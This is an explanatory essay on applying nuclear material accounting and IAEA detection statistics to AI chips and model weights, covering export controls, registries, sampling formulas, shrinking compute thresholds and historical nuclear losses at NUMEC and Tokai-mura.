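# Material accounting for AI chips and model weights

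## What is counted, and what the count is for

Material accounting means keeping records of the stocks and transfers of a good and comparing them with physical checks to detect losses. Banks do it with cash, pharmacies with morphine, and nuclear inspectors with uranium and plutonium. Much of the method's vocabulary comes from nuclear inspectors. The accountant calculates the expected stock by taking the last stock found, adding what came in, and subtracting what went out, then compares the result with a count or measurement of what is there. Whether anyone would notice a difference depends on how exact the records and the measurement are, and on whether the records cover everything that exists.

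Researchers have proposed the same treatment for the inputs of advanced AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction with nuclear material accountancy. Haydn Belfield, who co-led a 2024 report on computing power, drew the comparison with uranium in *Artificial intelligence*, the University of Cambridge's press release on the report. He argued that AI regulators could, like nuclear regulators, focus on an input that has to go through a long and expensive process. How well the comparison holds depends on what kind of things the inputs are.

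### The chip and its route

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models. Other chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the H100 as one logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with five stacks of fast memory. The H200, released in 2024, has the same die and six stacks of a newer memory. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has put sales of this generation outside China at 4 million chips for $100 billion. That is about $25,000 per chip, according to *Methodology*, which documents the sales estimates of the research group Epoch AI. Few buyers want just one chip, and a typical H100 server holds eight. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips mostly ship in racks of 72, which analysts estimate are priced at $2.6 million to $3.5 million each.

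An accountant therefore has to decide whether one item is a die, a packaged chip, a server or a rack. People in the industry do not always use the same unit. In late 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwell chips shipped. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell package contains two, so Epoch AI reads the figure as 3 million packages. Both numbers are correct, but a ledger that recorded the seller's count in dies and the buyer's in packages would show half the stock missing. Once the parties agree on the unit, chips allow item accounting, the counting of separate, identifiable objects. Uranium in a processing plant, by contrast, is a bulk substance that has to be weighed and sampled.

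Several companies handle an AI chip before it reaches a data centre. Nvidia designs its chips but does not fabricate them. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes the dies on silicon wafers, and some dies fail their tests and become scrap. TSMC also does much of the packaging, which joins each good die to its memory, and specialist assembly and test firms do some of it. The packaged chips are then built into servers. According to a 2023 estimate that Epoch AI cites, servers that Nvidia packaged itself brought in about a fifth of its data-centre revenue, which leaves most of the assembly to firms such as Dell and Supermicro. The server maker may ship straight to a large cloud company, or it may sell to a distributor, who sells to a reseller, who sells to whoever is fitting out a data centre. Google's TPU chips have a shorter supply chain. Google sets the architecture, Broadcom does the physical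 design and orders the chips from TSMC, and Google buys them from Broadcom.

At each of these handovers, the sender's and receiver's records may not match. Handovers near the start of the supply chain are much easier to watch because few plants make the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring AI training, counted fewer than two dozen plants in the world able to make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, which includes all the leading AI chips. There are more firms further down the chain. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, finds gaps in enforcement at resellers and distributors, although US rules already require exporters to trace goods to their end-users. A chip's chain of custody is the record of who is responsible for it at each stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for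 AI* (2025) proposes holding the last holder in that record responsible if a chip is diverted, which would give every firm a reason to check on its customers.

At a data centre, the chips may have no single holder. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) recounts that US officials have had to allow for arrangements in which different companies own the building, guard it, own the chips, handle cyber security and use the computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not settle who uses it, since many are available through cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* accordingly counts the computing a developer uses separately from the computing it owns.

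### Measuring computing power

Chips differ greatly in computing power, so a bare count of them can mislead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip model into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. About one and a half of Amazon's weaker Trainium2 chips make one H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's cumulative stock had passed 15 million H100e by early 2026.

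US export rules use another unit, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × length in bits of the numbers processed

An H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives its total processing performance (TPP), which Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* reports as 15,832. The H100 has the same die and scores about the same. Chips usually perform twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so TPP is much the same for any length, which makes it convenient as a legal threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, made a TPP below 21,000 one condition for reviewing sales to China case by case. Officials can also add up the scores of all the chips at a site. A total of 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to The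 Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Both units measure nominal capacity, and a total in either unit does not show where any particular chip is. The totals also depend on the stage at which a chip is counted. Epoch AI tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, whether or not they are running. When Amazon announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", Epoch AI had to guess whether that meant delivered or working.

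### The weights file

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored in one or more files, and anyone with those files and enough chips can run the model. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive or in the combined memory of two H200 chips.

An inventory can reveal that a server was stolen, but not that a file of model weights was copied, because the original stays in place unchanged. The copy has no serial number of its own, and nobody can tell it from the original by examining the two. Copies are also easier to make and move than chips, since they require neither a foundry nor a truck.

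Developers also copy weights on purpose. They load a model's weights onto many machines to serve many customers, so the lawful number of copies can rise and fall with demand, and a ledger would have to record each change. In the University of Cambridge release, one reason for regulating hardware is that somebody has to physically possess a chip, while data and algorithms can in theory multiply without limit.

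### Dual-use goods and export control

Officials have called both chips and advanced models dual-use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information* describes a dual-use item as one that has civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the reasoning for chips, which is that advanced chips can train AI models that can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. A single purchase can mix the two kinds of use. C4ADS lists a contract at Minzu University of China that covers both a facial-recognition server and the fitting-out of a smart classroom. In January 2025 the bureau also applied the term to certain advanced closed-weight models, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights.

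Most holders of a dual-use good are legitimate, so finding one on the premises does not prove wrongdoing, though finding a nerve agent might. An inspector needs to know who owns the good and what they do with it.

Export control law governs who may send certain goods abroad, to whom and for what purpose. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a list of controlled goods and gives each entry a control list number, formally an Export Control Classification Number. The bureau's *Definitions of Terms* explains how to read these numbers. The first digit is the category. Category 0 covers nuclear materials, 1 includes microorganisms and toxins, 3 covers electronics and 4 covers computers. The letter that follows is the type of item, such as A for equipment, D for software or E for technology. AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers containing them fall under 4A090. Holland & Knight's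 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS created a number for model weights, 4E091, in January 2025 and removed it in November 2026.

A licence is the agency's permission for a particular transaction, and only a small share of exports needs one. The requirement may depend on the item's control list number and destination country, on the end use (what the buyer will do with the item), or on the end-user, whom BIS defines as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses it. US law also applies after the goods leave the country. If a buyer in one country sends a US item to another, that is a re-export and may need its own licence. Sending non-public data electronically to a recipient abroad also counts as an export.

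The definition of an end-user assumes that the person who receives an item also uses it, but when computing is rented, one party receives the chips and another uses them. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that Chinese companies could use data centres outside China to rent capacity on chips that US rules generally barred exporters from shipping to them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that since November 2026 a licence can depend on who gets the computing as well as on where the hardware goes.

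### Licence, registry and inventory

People discussing chip tracking often confuse three kinds of record. When a US firm wants to sell a server to a company in Singapore, an official decides whether to license the sale to that buyer for that use, relying largely on what the applicant has declared. The licence does not establish that the server arrived, or where it was a year later.

A registry is a central record of who holds each identified item and where, updated at each transfer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sketches a version in which owners register their chips and the chips' locations with a regulator, and the parties to every sale must update the entry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that producers, sellers and resellers report transfers, so that policymakers can see how much computing power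 each actor possesses. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk points to existing registries for fissile material, company shares and cars, and adds that manufacturers already give advanced chips unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. With a registry, a regulator can look up who is supposed to have the Singapore server today, but the entry reflects only what was last reported.

An inventory is the holder's own list of what it has, or the act of checking that list against the items themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes checking in two directions. An inspector can start from a registry entry and confirm that the registered owner still controls the chip, which reveals missing items. Or the inspector can start in a data centre and look for clusters of chips that appear in no registry, which tests whether the declaration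 is complete. The second check is harder because the inspector has to know which data centres to visit. The Cambridge release warns that a registry could itself create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

Any of these records can be in order while another is wrong. The Singapore company may hold a valid licence for a server it sold last month. The registry may show the right owner but the wrong building. Every item in a warehouse may match the inventory list even though nobody had permission to send the stock there.

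### Four goods compared

Chips and weights differ from older controlled goods, and from each other, in three ways that affect how to account for them. *Copying* is whether a holder can make more of the item from the item itself. *Remote use* is whether someone can benefit from the item without having it. A chip can be under "effective control", the US export law term for keeping an item in one's possession or under lock, while a stranger on another continent uses it. *Verification by appearance* is the risk that something that only looks like the item will pass a check. GZERO Media reports that in one pending case, smugglers allegedly showed American inspectors dummy servers.

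| | Copying | Remote use | Verification by appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plutonium** | No. More of it takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant. | No. The user must have the metal. | A sealed can may hold something else; instruments can measure its radiation and heat. |
| **A pathogen** | Yes. A small sample grows into a large one. | No. The user must have the organism. | A vial's label does not prove its contents; a laboratory test can identify them. |
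| **An AI chip** | No. More of them takes a foundry. | Yes. Customers rent its computing over a network. | A casing or a serial-number label may be false; an electronic test can query the chip itself. |
| **A weights file** | Yes. Copies are exact and nearly free. | Yes. Customers send requests to a model on someone else's server. | A file's name and size prove little; a digital fingerprint can confirm its contents but not that it is the only copy. |

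Model weights can be copied, as pathogens can, but chips and plutonium cannot. Both chips and weights can be used remotely, and neither plutonium nor pathogens offer a precedent for that.

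## The arithmetic of detecting a loss

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material from them to weapons. Its basic tool is the material balance, which covers one defined area, such as a plant or a store, over one period, commonly a year. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines material unaccounted for (MUF) as the difference between the stock in the books and the stock that people find:

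MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store opens the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. The book total is then 110 kg. If the staff find 109 kg, MUF is 1 kg, and if they find 111 kg, it is minus 1 kg, an apparent gain. Accountants can do the same subtraction for a single delivery. When the sender records 100 kg of powder in a drum and the recipient measures 95 kg, the shipper-receiver difference is 5 kg.

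### Measurement error

In a plant that processes powders and liquids, MUF is almost never zero, even if nobody has taken anything. Some material sticks to the equipment, and every measurement is a little off. The IAEA's expected errors, which date from the 1970s, are 0.2% of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, 4% in a scrap store and 25% in a waste store. These figures are standard deviations, which measure the typical size of an error. About two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the truth, and about 95% within two.

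Taking more measurements averages out random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium in 800 batches of 10 kg and measures each batch to within 1%, or 0.1 kg. If the errors are random, the high and low readings largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is 0.1 × √800, or about 2.8 kg. But if the instrument reads 1% too high every time, the errors add up, and the total is 80 kg too high.

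### False alarms and missed losses

An inspector has to decide how large MUF must be to raise an alarm. The standard deviation of MUF, σ, combines the errors in all four terms of the balance. If nothing is missing, MUF follows a bell curve centred on zero, so an inspector who sets the threshold at 1.65σ will raise a false alarm in about 5% of balances.

Now suppose that someone has removed an amount L. The bell curve keeps its shape, but its centre moves from zero to L. To catch the loss 95% of the time, the inspector needs 95% of the curve to lie above the alarm threshold, so the centre has to be another 1.65σ higher:

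L = 1.65σ + 1.65σ = 3.3σ

*Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) uses this derivation of the factor of 3.3. Smaller losses often go undetected. The inspector has an even chance of detecting a loss of 1.65σ and about a one in four chance of detecting one of 1σ.

With the same instruments, the inspector can reduce false alarms only by missing more losses. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% means raising the threshold to 2.33σ, which lowers the chance of catching a 3.3σ loss from 95% to about 83%. An inspectorate that closes a hundred balances a year would get about five false alarms at the 5% rate and one at the 1% rate, and would have to investigate each one as if it were a real loss.

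### A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium

How much loss an inspector can tolerate depends on what a thief could do with the missing material. The IAEA's significant quantity is the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

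A large reprocessing plant may handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. At 1% error:

- σ is 80 kg.
- The alarm threshold, 1.65σ, is about 132 kg.
- The loss that an inspector would catch 95% of the time, 3.3σ, is about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

If someone takes 8 kg, the centre of the bell curve moves by a tenth of a standard deviation. The chance of an alarm rises from 5% to about 6%, so the yearly balance is almost no help in detecting the loss of enough material for one bomb. To detect the loss of 8 kg with 95% confidence, the plant would need a σ of at most 2.4 kg, which is 0.03% of the material it handles. At 1% error, only a plant handling less than about 250 kg a year could meet that limit.

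Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports a similar result for a real plant. The physicist Marvin Miller calculated in 1990 that the smallest loss inspectors could expect to detect at Japan's Rokkasho plant, with yearly inventories, was 246 kg. According to Lyman, the IAEA for a time accepted a looser goal based on what instruments could detect at a given plant. That goal was achievable, but it was no longer tied to the amount of material needed for a bomb.

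Lyman also argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as people do at airports. At this scale, accepting a false alarm in one balance out of five would reduce the loss detectable 95% of the time only from 263 kg to about 200 kg. Better measurement and smaller balances make much more difference.

### Detecting a loss in time

Inspectors need to discover a theft before the thief can build a bomb, so the IAEA estimates how long it would take to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon. This conversion time is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The estimates assume that the thief has already built and tested everything else.

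The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary based its timeliness goals on these estimates. Inspectors were to detect the abrupt diversion of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. The IAEA could allow more time in states where it had found no sign of undeclared activity.

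Closing the balance more often reveals losses sooner, and it makes smaller losses detectable because less material passes through in each period. If the 8-tonne plant closed its books every week, it would handle about 154 kg per balance, and σ would be about 1.5 kg. With 52 tests a year, the inspector must set a higher threshold to keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5%. Even so, the loss detectable 95% of the time in a single week would be about 7 kg, just under a significant quantity. This figure leaves out the error in measuring what is inside the pipes and tanks. Lyman points out that a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators who want frequent balances have to estimate the material in process while the plant is running.

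Frequent balances are also less effective against a thief who steals slowly. Bonner and colleagues simulated a plant with twelve monthly balances and a 5% yearly chance of a false alarm. A test that looked at each month's MUF separately caught a single theft of three standard deviations 58% of the time. When the thief took slightly more in total but spread it evenly over the year, the same test caught it only 7% of the time. Tests that add up small discrepancies from month to month caught the slow theft 74% of the time and the sudden one at least 80% of the time. But in a version of the plant where much of the error carried over between months, even the best possible test caught the slow theft only 15% of the time.

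### Counting items

Item accounting also works for nuclear material in units such as fuel assemblies and sealed drums. For an area that holds only such items, the IAEA expects MUF to be exactly zero. Interpreting one missing assembly requires no statistics, because either the records are wrong or the assembly is gone.

A thief can get around the count by leaving something in the missing item's place. The totals then agree, and an inspector has to open or measure the items to find the false ones. With thousands of items, the inspector will usually check a random sample. How many checks are enough depends on the following quantities:

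- N is the number of items on the list.
- d is the number of false items among them.
- b is the chance the inspector will accept of missing all the false items.

If the inspector checks n items at random, any one false item escapes with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all d of them escape is roughly (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. Setting that equal to b and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

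n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 servers, of which 50 are false, and an inspector accepts a 5% chance of missing all 50. The fiftieth root of 0.05 is about 0.9418, so n is 1,000 × (1 − 0.9418), or 58.2, which the IAEA rounds up to 59 checks. The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed, because an inspector who never checks the same server twice is a little more likely to find a false one than the formula assumes.

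The effort depends heavily on how many false items there are to find:

| False servers among 1,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of selecting at least one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 59 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 1 | 950 |

The size of the data centre matters much less than the share of its servers that are false. With 500 false servers among 10,000, the inspector needs 60 checks, only one more than in the smaller data centre. The inspector does not know d in advance, so the IAEA calculates it from the significant quantity, as the number of items a diverter would have to empty to collect that much. If each server holds eight chips and the loss of 400 chips would matter, d is 50.

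The IAEA usually sets the chance of selecting a false item below 95%, at 20%, 50% or 90%. For the 1,000 servers, inspectors would need 5, 14 or 46 checks respectively.

### Recognising a false item

All these figures assume the inspector recognises a false server when checking one. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a false item from the chance of identifying it as false, and the inspector needs to do both. If the test works on only half of the false servers, the inspector needs 117 checks instead of 59. If the test cannot distinguish a false server from a real one, the inspector can check all 1,000 and still find nothing.

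The diverter will probably make all the false items in the same way, so a test that fails on one is likely to fail on the rest. If there is an even chance that the inspector's test is useless against this design, the chance of detection cannot rise above 50%, however many servers the inspector checks. Smugglers who use dummy servers rely on this weakness, and more visits with the same test would not correct it.

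The IAEA sorts false items by how much material is missing. A gross defect is missing all or most of its material, a partial defect still contains some fraction of it, and a bias defect is missing only a little. For servers, an empty casing would be a gross defect and a machine with four of its eight chips removed a partial one. An inspector might find the empty casing by looking inside, but would need an electronic test to detect a chip swapped for a weaker one in the same package. To save effort, inspectors often apply a quick test to many items and a precise one to a few.

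### Applying the method to chips

A count of chips has no measurement error in the nuclear sense. Imagine a cloud company that starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and ships 500. If its staff then find 11,480, MUF is 20, and imprecise weighing cannot explain the difference. If the company has kept serial numbers, it can also identify the 20 missing chips, which no plutonium plant can do with its powder. The count would be just as exact with a million chips, so this part of accounting is much easier for chips than for nuclear material.

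The uncertainty is elsewhere. Some of it concerns identity, since an accountant who does not check the chips themselves has only counted labels.

Timing also complicates the count. If a supplier sends 10,000 chips a week and each takes three weeks to arrive, 30,000 chips are in transit at any moment. Supplier and customer can both keep perfect books and still disagree by that amount on 31 December. The IAEA matches each recorded shipment with a recorded receipt, and chip registries would need to do the same. A holder can also exploit timing by borrowing chips to hide a loss. Nuclear inspectors watch for operators who bring in material from another site for the day of the inspection, so that it is counted at both. They respond by visiting related sites at the same time or arriving at short notice. Chip inspectors could compare serial numbers between sites if they could read them reliably.

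A dishonest holder can also hide a loss in write-offs. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries such as discards and transfers to waste, which an operator can adjust to get the balance it wants. A data centre has similar entries for chips that failed, were returned to the manufacturer or were sent to a recycler. If the cloud company records its 20 missing chips as failures and nobody asks to see the failed chips, MUF returns to zero.

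Undeclared stock is the most serious problem, because the balance cannot reveal it. Suppose the cloud company also bought 3,000 chips through a subsidiary and installed them in a building it never declared. Its true receipts and true closing stock are both 3,000 higher than the books show, so the two omissions cancel in the equation and MUF does not change. Sampling does not help either, since the inspector draws the sample from the declared list. To test whether the list is complete, an inspector needs evidence from outside it, such as the supplier's shipping records.

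### A significant quantity of computing power

Before choosing a sample size, a chip inspector would have to decide how many missing chips would matter. No physical constant determines that number, and even the IAEA's figure of 8 kg for plutonium is partly a convention. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites lower estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group. To make a 20-kiloton bomb, a builder with low technical skill would need 6 kg of plutonium and a highly skilled one 3 kg.

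For AI, a regulator could start from a capability that would be dangerous in the wrong hands and ask how much computation it takes to train a model with that capability. The number of chips follows from:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds available)

An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. If a developer achieves 40% of that, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,500 H100s to finish in 90 days, or about 8,000 to finish in a year.

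Someone with half as many chips can train the same model in twice the time, but waiting cannot make up for a shortage of plutonium in a bomb. A significant quantity of compute is therefore a number of chips multiplied by a period. The length of the training run corresponds to the nuclear conversion time, so an inspector would want to find the missing chips before the run ended. A smaller theft is harder to detect, but the inspector has more time to find it because training takes longer with fewer chips.

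The figure also depends on what the thief wants to do. A thief who already has a trained model's weights does not have to pay for training, and a couple of chips may be enough to run the model. The number of chips that matters then depends on how many copies the thief wants to run and how fast.

### Why the threshold shrinks

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as today, but the computation needed for a given AI capability falls every year because researchers find better training methods. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C/g^t operations after t years.

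Estimates of g have risen. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) quotes an older rate of one doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used threefold a year and projected a total gain of about 27-fold by the end of 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put the rate at about sixfold a year. It placed models that had taken different tests on a single capability scale, so that models from different years could be compared. Epoch AI describes the next step as combining the capability trend with data on training compute to work out how much of the improvement came from added computation and how much from better software.

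The differences between these rates add up quickly. The table starts from the 32,500 H100s needed to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days and shows how many would reach the same capability in later years. The last column uses the sampling formula to give the number of checks needed, in a stock of 100,000 eight-chip servers, for a 95% chance of selecting at least one false server. It assumes a diverter has replaced just enough servers to collect the chips in the sixfold column.

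| Years from now | H100s at 1.7-fold a year | H100s at threefold | H100s at sixfold | Servers to check, at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,500 | 32,500 | 32,500 | 74 |
| 1 | 19,300 | 10,800 | 5,400 | 443 |
| 2 | 11,500 | 3,600 | 900 | 2,617 |
| 3 | 6,800 | 1,200 | 150 | 14,587 |

At the sixfold rate, inspectors whose checks took an afternoon at first would have to check about one server in seven within three years. The same gains weaken a fixed legal threshold. US export rules use a figure of 12 million TPP, which is about 750 H100s. Those chips would need almost eleven years to train a model with 10^26 operations. After two years of sixfold annual gains, they could train an equally capable model in under four months.

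Newer and cheaper chips add to the effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, on top of an assumed threefold annual gain from algorithms. It concludes that a monitoring scheme must either cover more compute over time or cover a large amount from the start.

Training compute can be a poor guide to a model's capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier, yet they would have fallen below the threshold of a regulator who had taken 10^26 operations as the significant quantity. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid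 slowdown calls* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason.

Chips still matter as algorithms improve. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a developer with better algorithms and more chips will still beat one with better algorithms alone. But the threshold for a fixed capability falls over time. If a government cares mainly about who is ahead, it should măsure a share of the world's compute, and the number of chips in that share may well grow. A diverter also has to know the better training methods to benefit from them, just as the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on the skill of its builder. A regulator could therefore defend several thresholds,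 but would have to revise any threshold for a fixed capability about as often as the methods improve. If they improve sixfold a year, the necessary computation halves every four to five months.

### Conservation

The balance equation and the sampling formula both assume that what leaves one place is missing there. The stock can still change without a transfer. Reactors produce plutonium, and one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14 years, so a store of it loses nearly 5% a year without any theft. Nuclear accountants can enter production and decay in the books like receipts and shipments because they can predict the amounts from physics.

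The assumption holds for chips as physical objects, because a stolen chip leaves an empty slot or a dummy that a good enough test can expose. But it fails for the computing that chips perform. If a company rents its chips to a forbidden customer overnight, every chip is still in its rack in the morning and MUF is zero.

The assumption fails altogether when a file is copied. Suppose a developer keeps 400 authorised copies of a model's weights, and a thief copies one of them. The opening stock was 400, nobody recorded a receipt or a shipment, and the closing stock is 400. L is zero however many copies the thief makes, so the chance of an alarm is no higher than if nothing had happened, and more exact counting cannot raise it. Sampling fails as well, because the thief has not replaced anything with a dummy. An inspector could open all 400 files, confirm that each is genuine, and still have no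 evidence about the stolen copy.

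## What nuclear and chemical inventories have and have not caught

Nuclear inspectors have never relied on the material balance alone. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to make them and accepted inspection by the IAEA. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how each state declares the amount and location of all its nuclear material. To do this, the state needs a national accounting system, in which plant operators keep records and a government office collects them and reports to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit the declared plants, measure material themselves, check the layout of the buildings and use surveillance equipment.

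Within a plant, the operator keeps separate material accounts for each area. THORP, at Sellafield in north-west England, dissolved spent reactor fuel to recover its plutonium and uranium. Each main part of the plant was a separate material balance area (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006, *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*). Staff shut the plant down for a physical inventory at least every six months. The IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, were continuously present, with their own instruments and sampling arrangements.

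Seals and cameras cover the time between inventories. If an inspector finds last year's seal on a store unbroken, nobody has to repeat last year's measurement. A camera above a door records whether anyone moved a cask between visits. Neither device measures the material, so if a sealed drum was wrongly labelled, the error remains. But they can help catch losses that the material balance would miss. A large plant's yearly balance can hardly detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, but whoever takes it still has to carry it out through a door, where a camera can record them. *Data*, by the Japanese campaign group CNIC, reports that the Japanese government has used this argument to defend its own plants. CNIC answers that material balances are still the core of the IAEA's system.

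### Uranium missing in Pennsylvania

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) ran a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, that made enriched uranium into material for reactor fuel and recovered uranium from scrap. The uranium belonged to the US government and was managed by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1955 the AEC had decided against strict accounting rules for private firms. It reasoned that firms would look after such valuable material because they would have to pay for losses, and that criminal penalties would deter theft. The audit office of the US Congress later traced the plant's troubles to this decision (GAO 1967).

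AEC surveyors kept finding the same faults at NUMEC. In 1962 they learned that the firm had taken no physical inventory for over a year, that its ledgers were incomplete and that it could not tell which part of the plant was losing uranium. The following February, two officials spent a day at the plant, and the AEC then called NUMEC's progress "very commendable". In 1964 surveyors found more uranium than the firm was accountable for under some contracts. This unexplained surplus cast doubt on how the firm sampled its scrap.

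The shortage came to light in the spring of 1965, when NUMEC was closing a large contract for a nuclear rocket programme. The AEC found that 53 kg of uranium-235 was missing, for which NUMEC would have owed about $735,000. NUMEC objected that the count left out uranium caught in some 700 used air filters. It also dug up old burial pits and recovered 7.4 kg. In November an AEC team estimated that the plant had lost 178 kg since it opened. The team could explain 84.2 kg of this through known routes such as drains, chimneys and buried waste. The other 93.8 kg was MUF, almost four times what the IAEA now treats as a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

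The surviving records were too poor to take the inquiry much further. NUMEC's foremen collected slips for transfers within the plant, but sometimes lost them or threw them away. Staff had mixed uranium from different contracts, and supervisors had destroyed many production records in a clean-up during a strike in early 1964. GAO could not determine whether the uranium had been lost during work on the rocket contract or whether that contract had absorbed losses from earlier jobs. Its auditors found no evidence of diversion, but thought the AEC should have considered stationing an inspector at the plant.

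The plant's totals up to the end of 1966 make a simple material balance:

| | Uranium-235 (kg, approximate) |
|---|---|
| Receipts since opening | 21,750 |
| Shipments since opening | 19,865 |
| Stock the books predict | 1,885 |
| Stock NUMEC reported | 1,625 |
| Difference | 260 |

The difference was 1.2% of receipts, the same rate that the AEC had calculated a year earlier and considered higher than at comparable plants, but not surprisingly so. The reported stock was also uncertain, because about half the inventory in spring 1967 was scrap residue. At the 4% error that the IAEA expects in a scrap store, half of 1,625 kg has a standard deviation of about 32 kg, which is more than a significant quantity even if nothing was taken.

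NUMEC settled the rocket contract by returning some material and paying for the rest, at a cost of about $929,000. GAO considered the government's financial interest reasonably well protected, but the payment did not show where the uranium was. Making a holder pay for losses is a good defence against outside thieves, because it gives the holder a reason to keep them out, but a poor one against a holder who diverts the material on purpose and is willing to pay the bill. AEC staff conceded at a 1966 briefing that a system built on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" might not reveal a deliberate diversion, according to minutes quoted in Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*. A regulator who trusted companies to look after AI chips because each one costs about $25,000 would be making the same presumption.

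Later evidence came from outside the accounts. In 1968 the director of the CIA asked for an investigation of NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, and his relationship with the Israeli government. Mattson presumes that CIA samples taken near Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona prompted the request. According to Mattson, those samples contained uranium enriched to 97.7%, a grade that came from only one American plant and went into naval fuel, which NUMEC processed. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that he had seen armed strangers loading what appeared to be canisters of uranium onto a truck one night in 1965.

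The journalist Seymour Hersh, however, reported that government investigators saw no meaningful correlation between the plant's uranium and the traces near Dimona. Mattson disputes this. Shapiro told the FBI that he knew of no diversion, and the Justice Department never prosecuted him. Mattson calls the evidence of a diversion strong but not incontrovertible. Much of the CIA's material is still secret. The US nuclear regulator expected 337 kg of uranium to remain unaccounted for after the plant was dismantled. GAO reviewed the affair again in a secret 1978 report, whose release only highlighted the mystery, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010).

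### Plutonium in the waste at Tokai-mura

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that a reprocessing plant in Tokai-mura, north of Tokyo, had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported that officials denied anyone had removed it. The plant had extracted about 6.9 tonnes in total. Averaged over 26 years, the shortfall was about 8 kg, or one significant quantity, a year.

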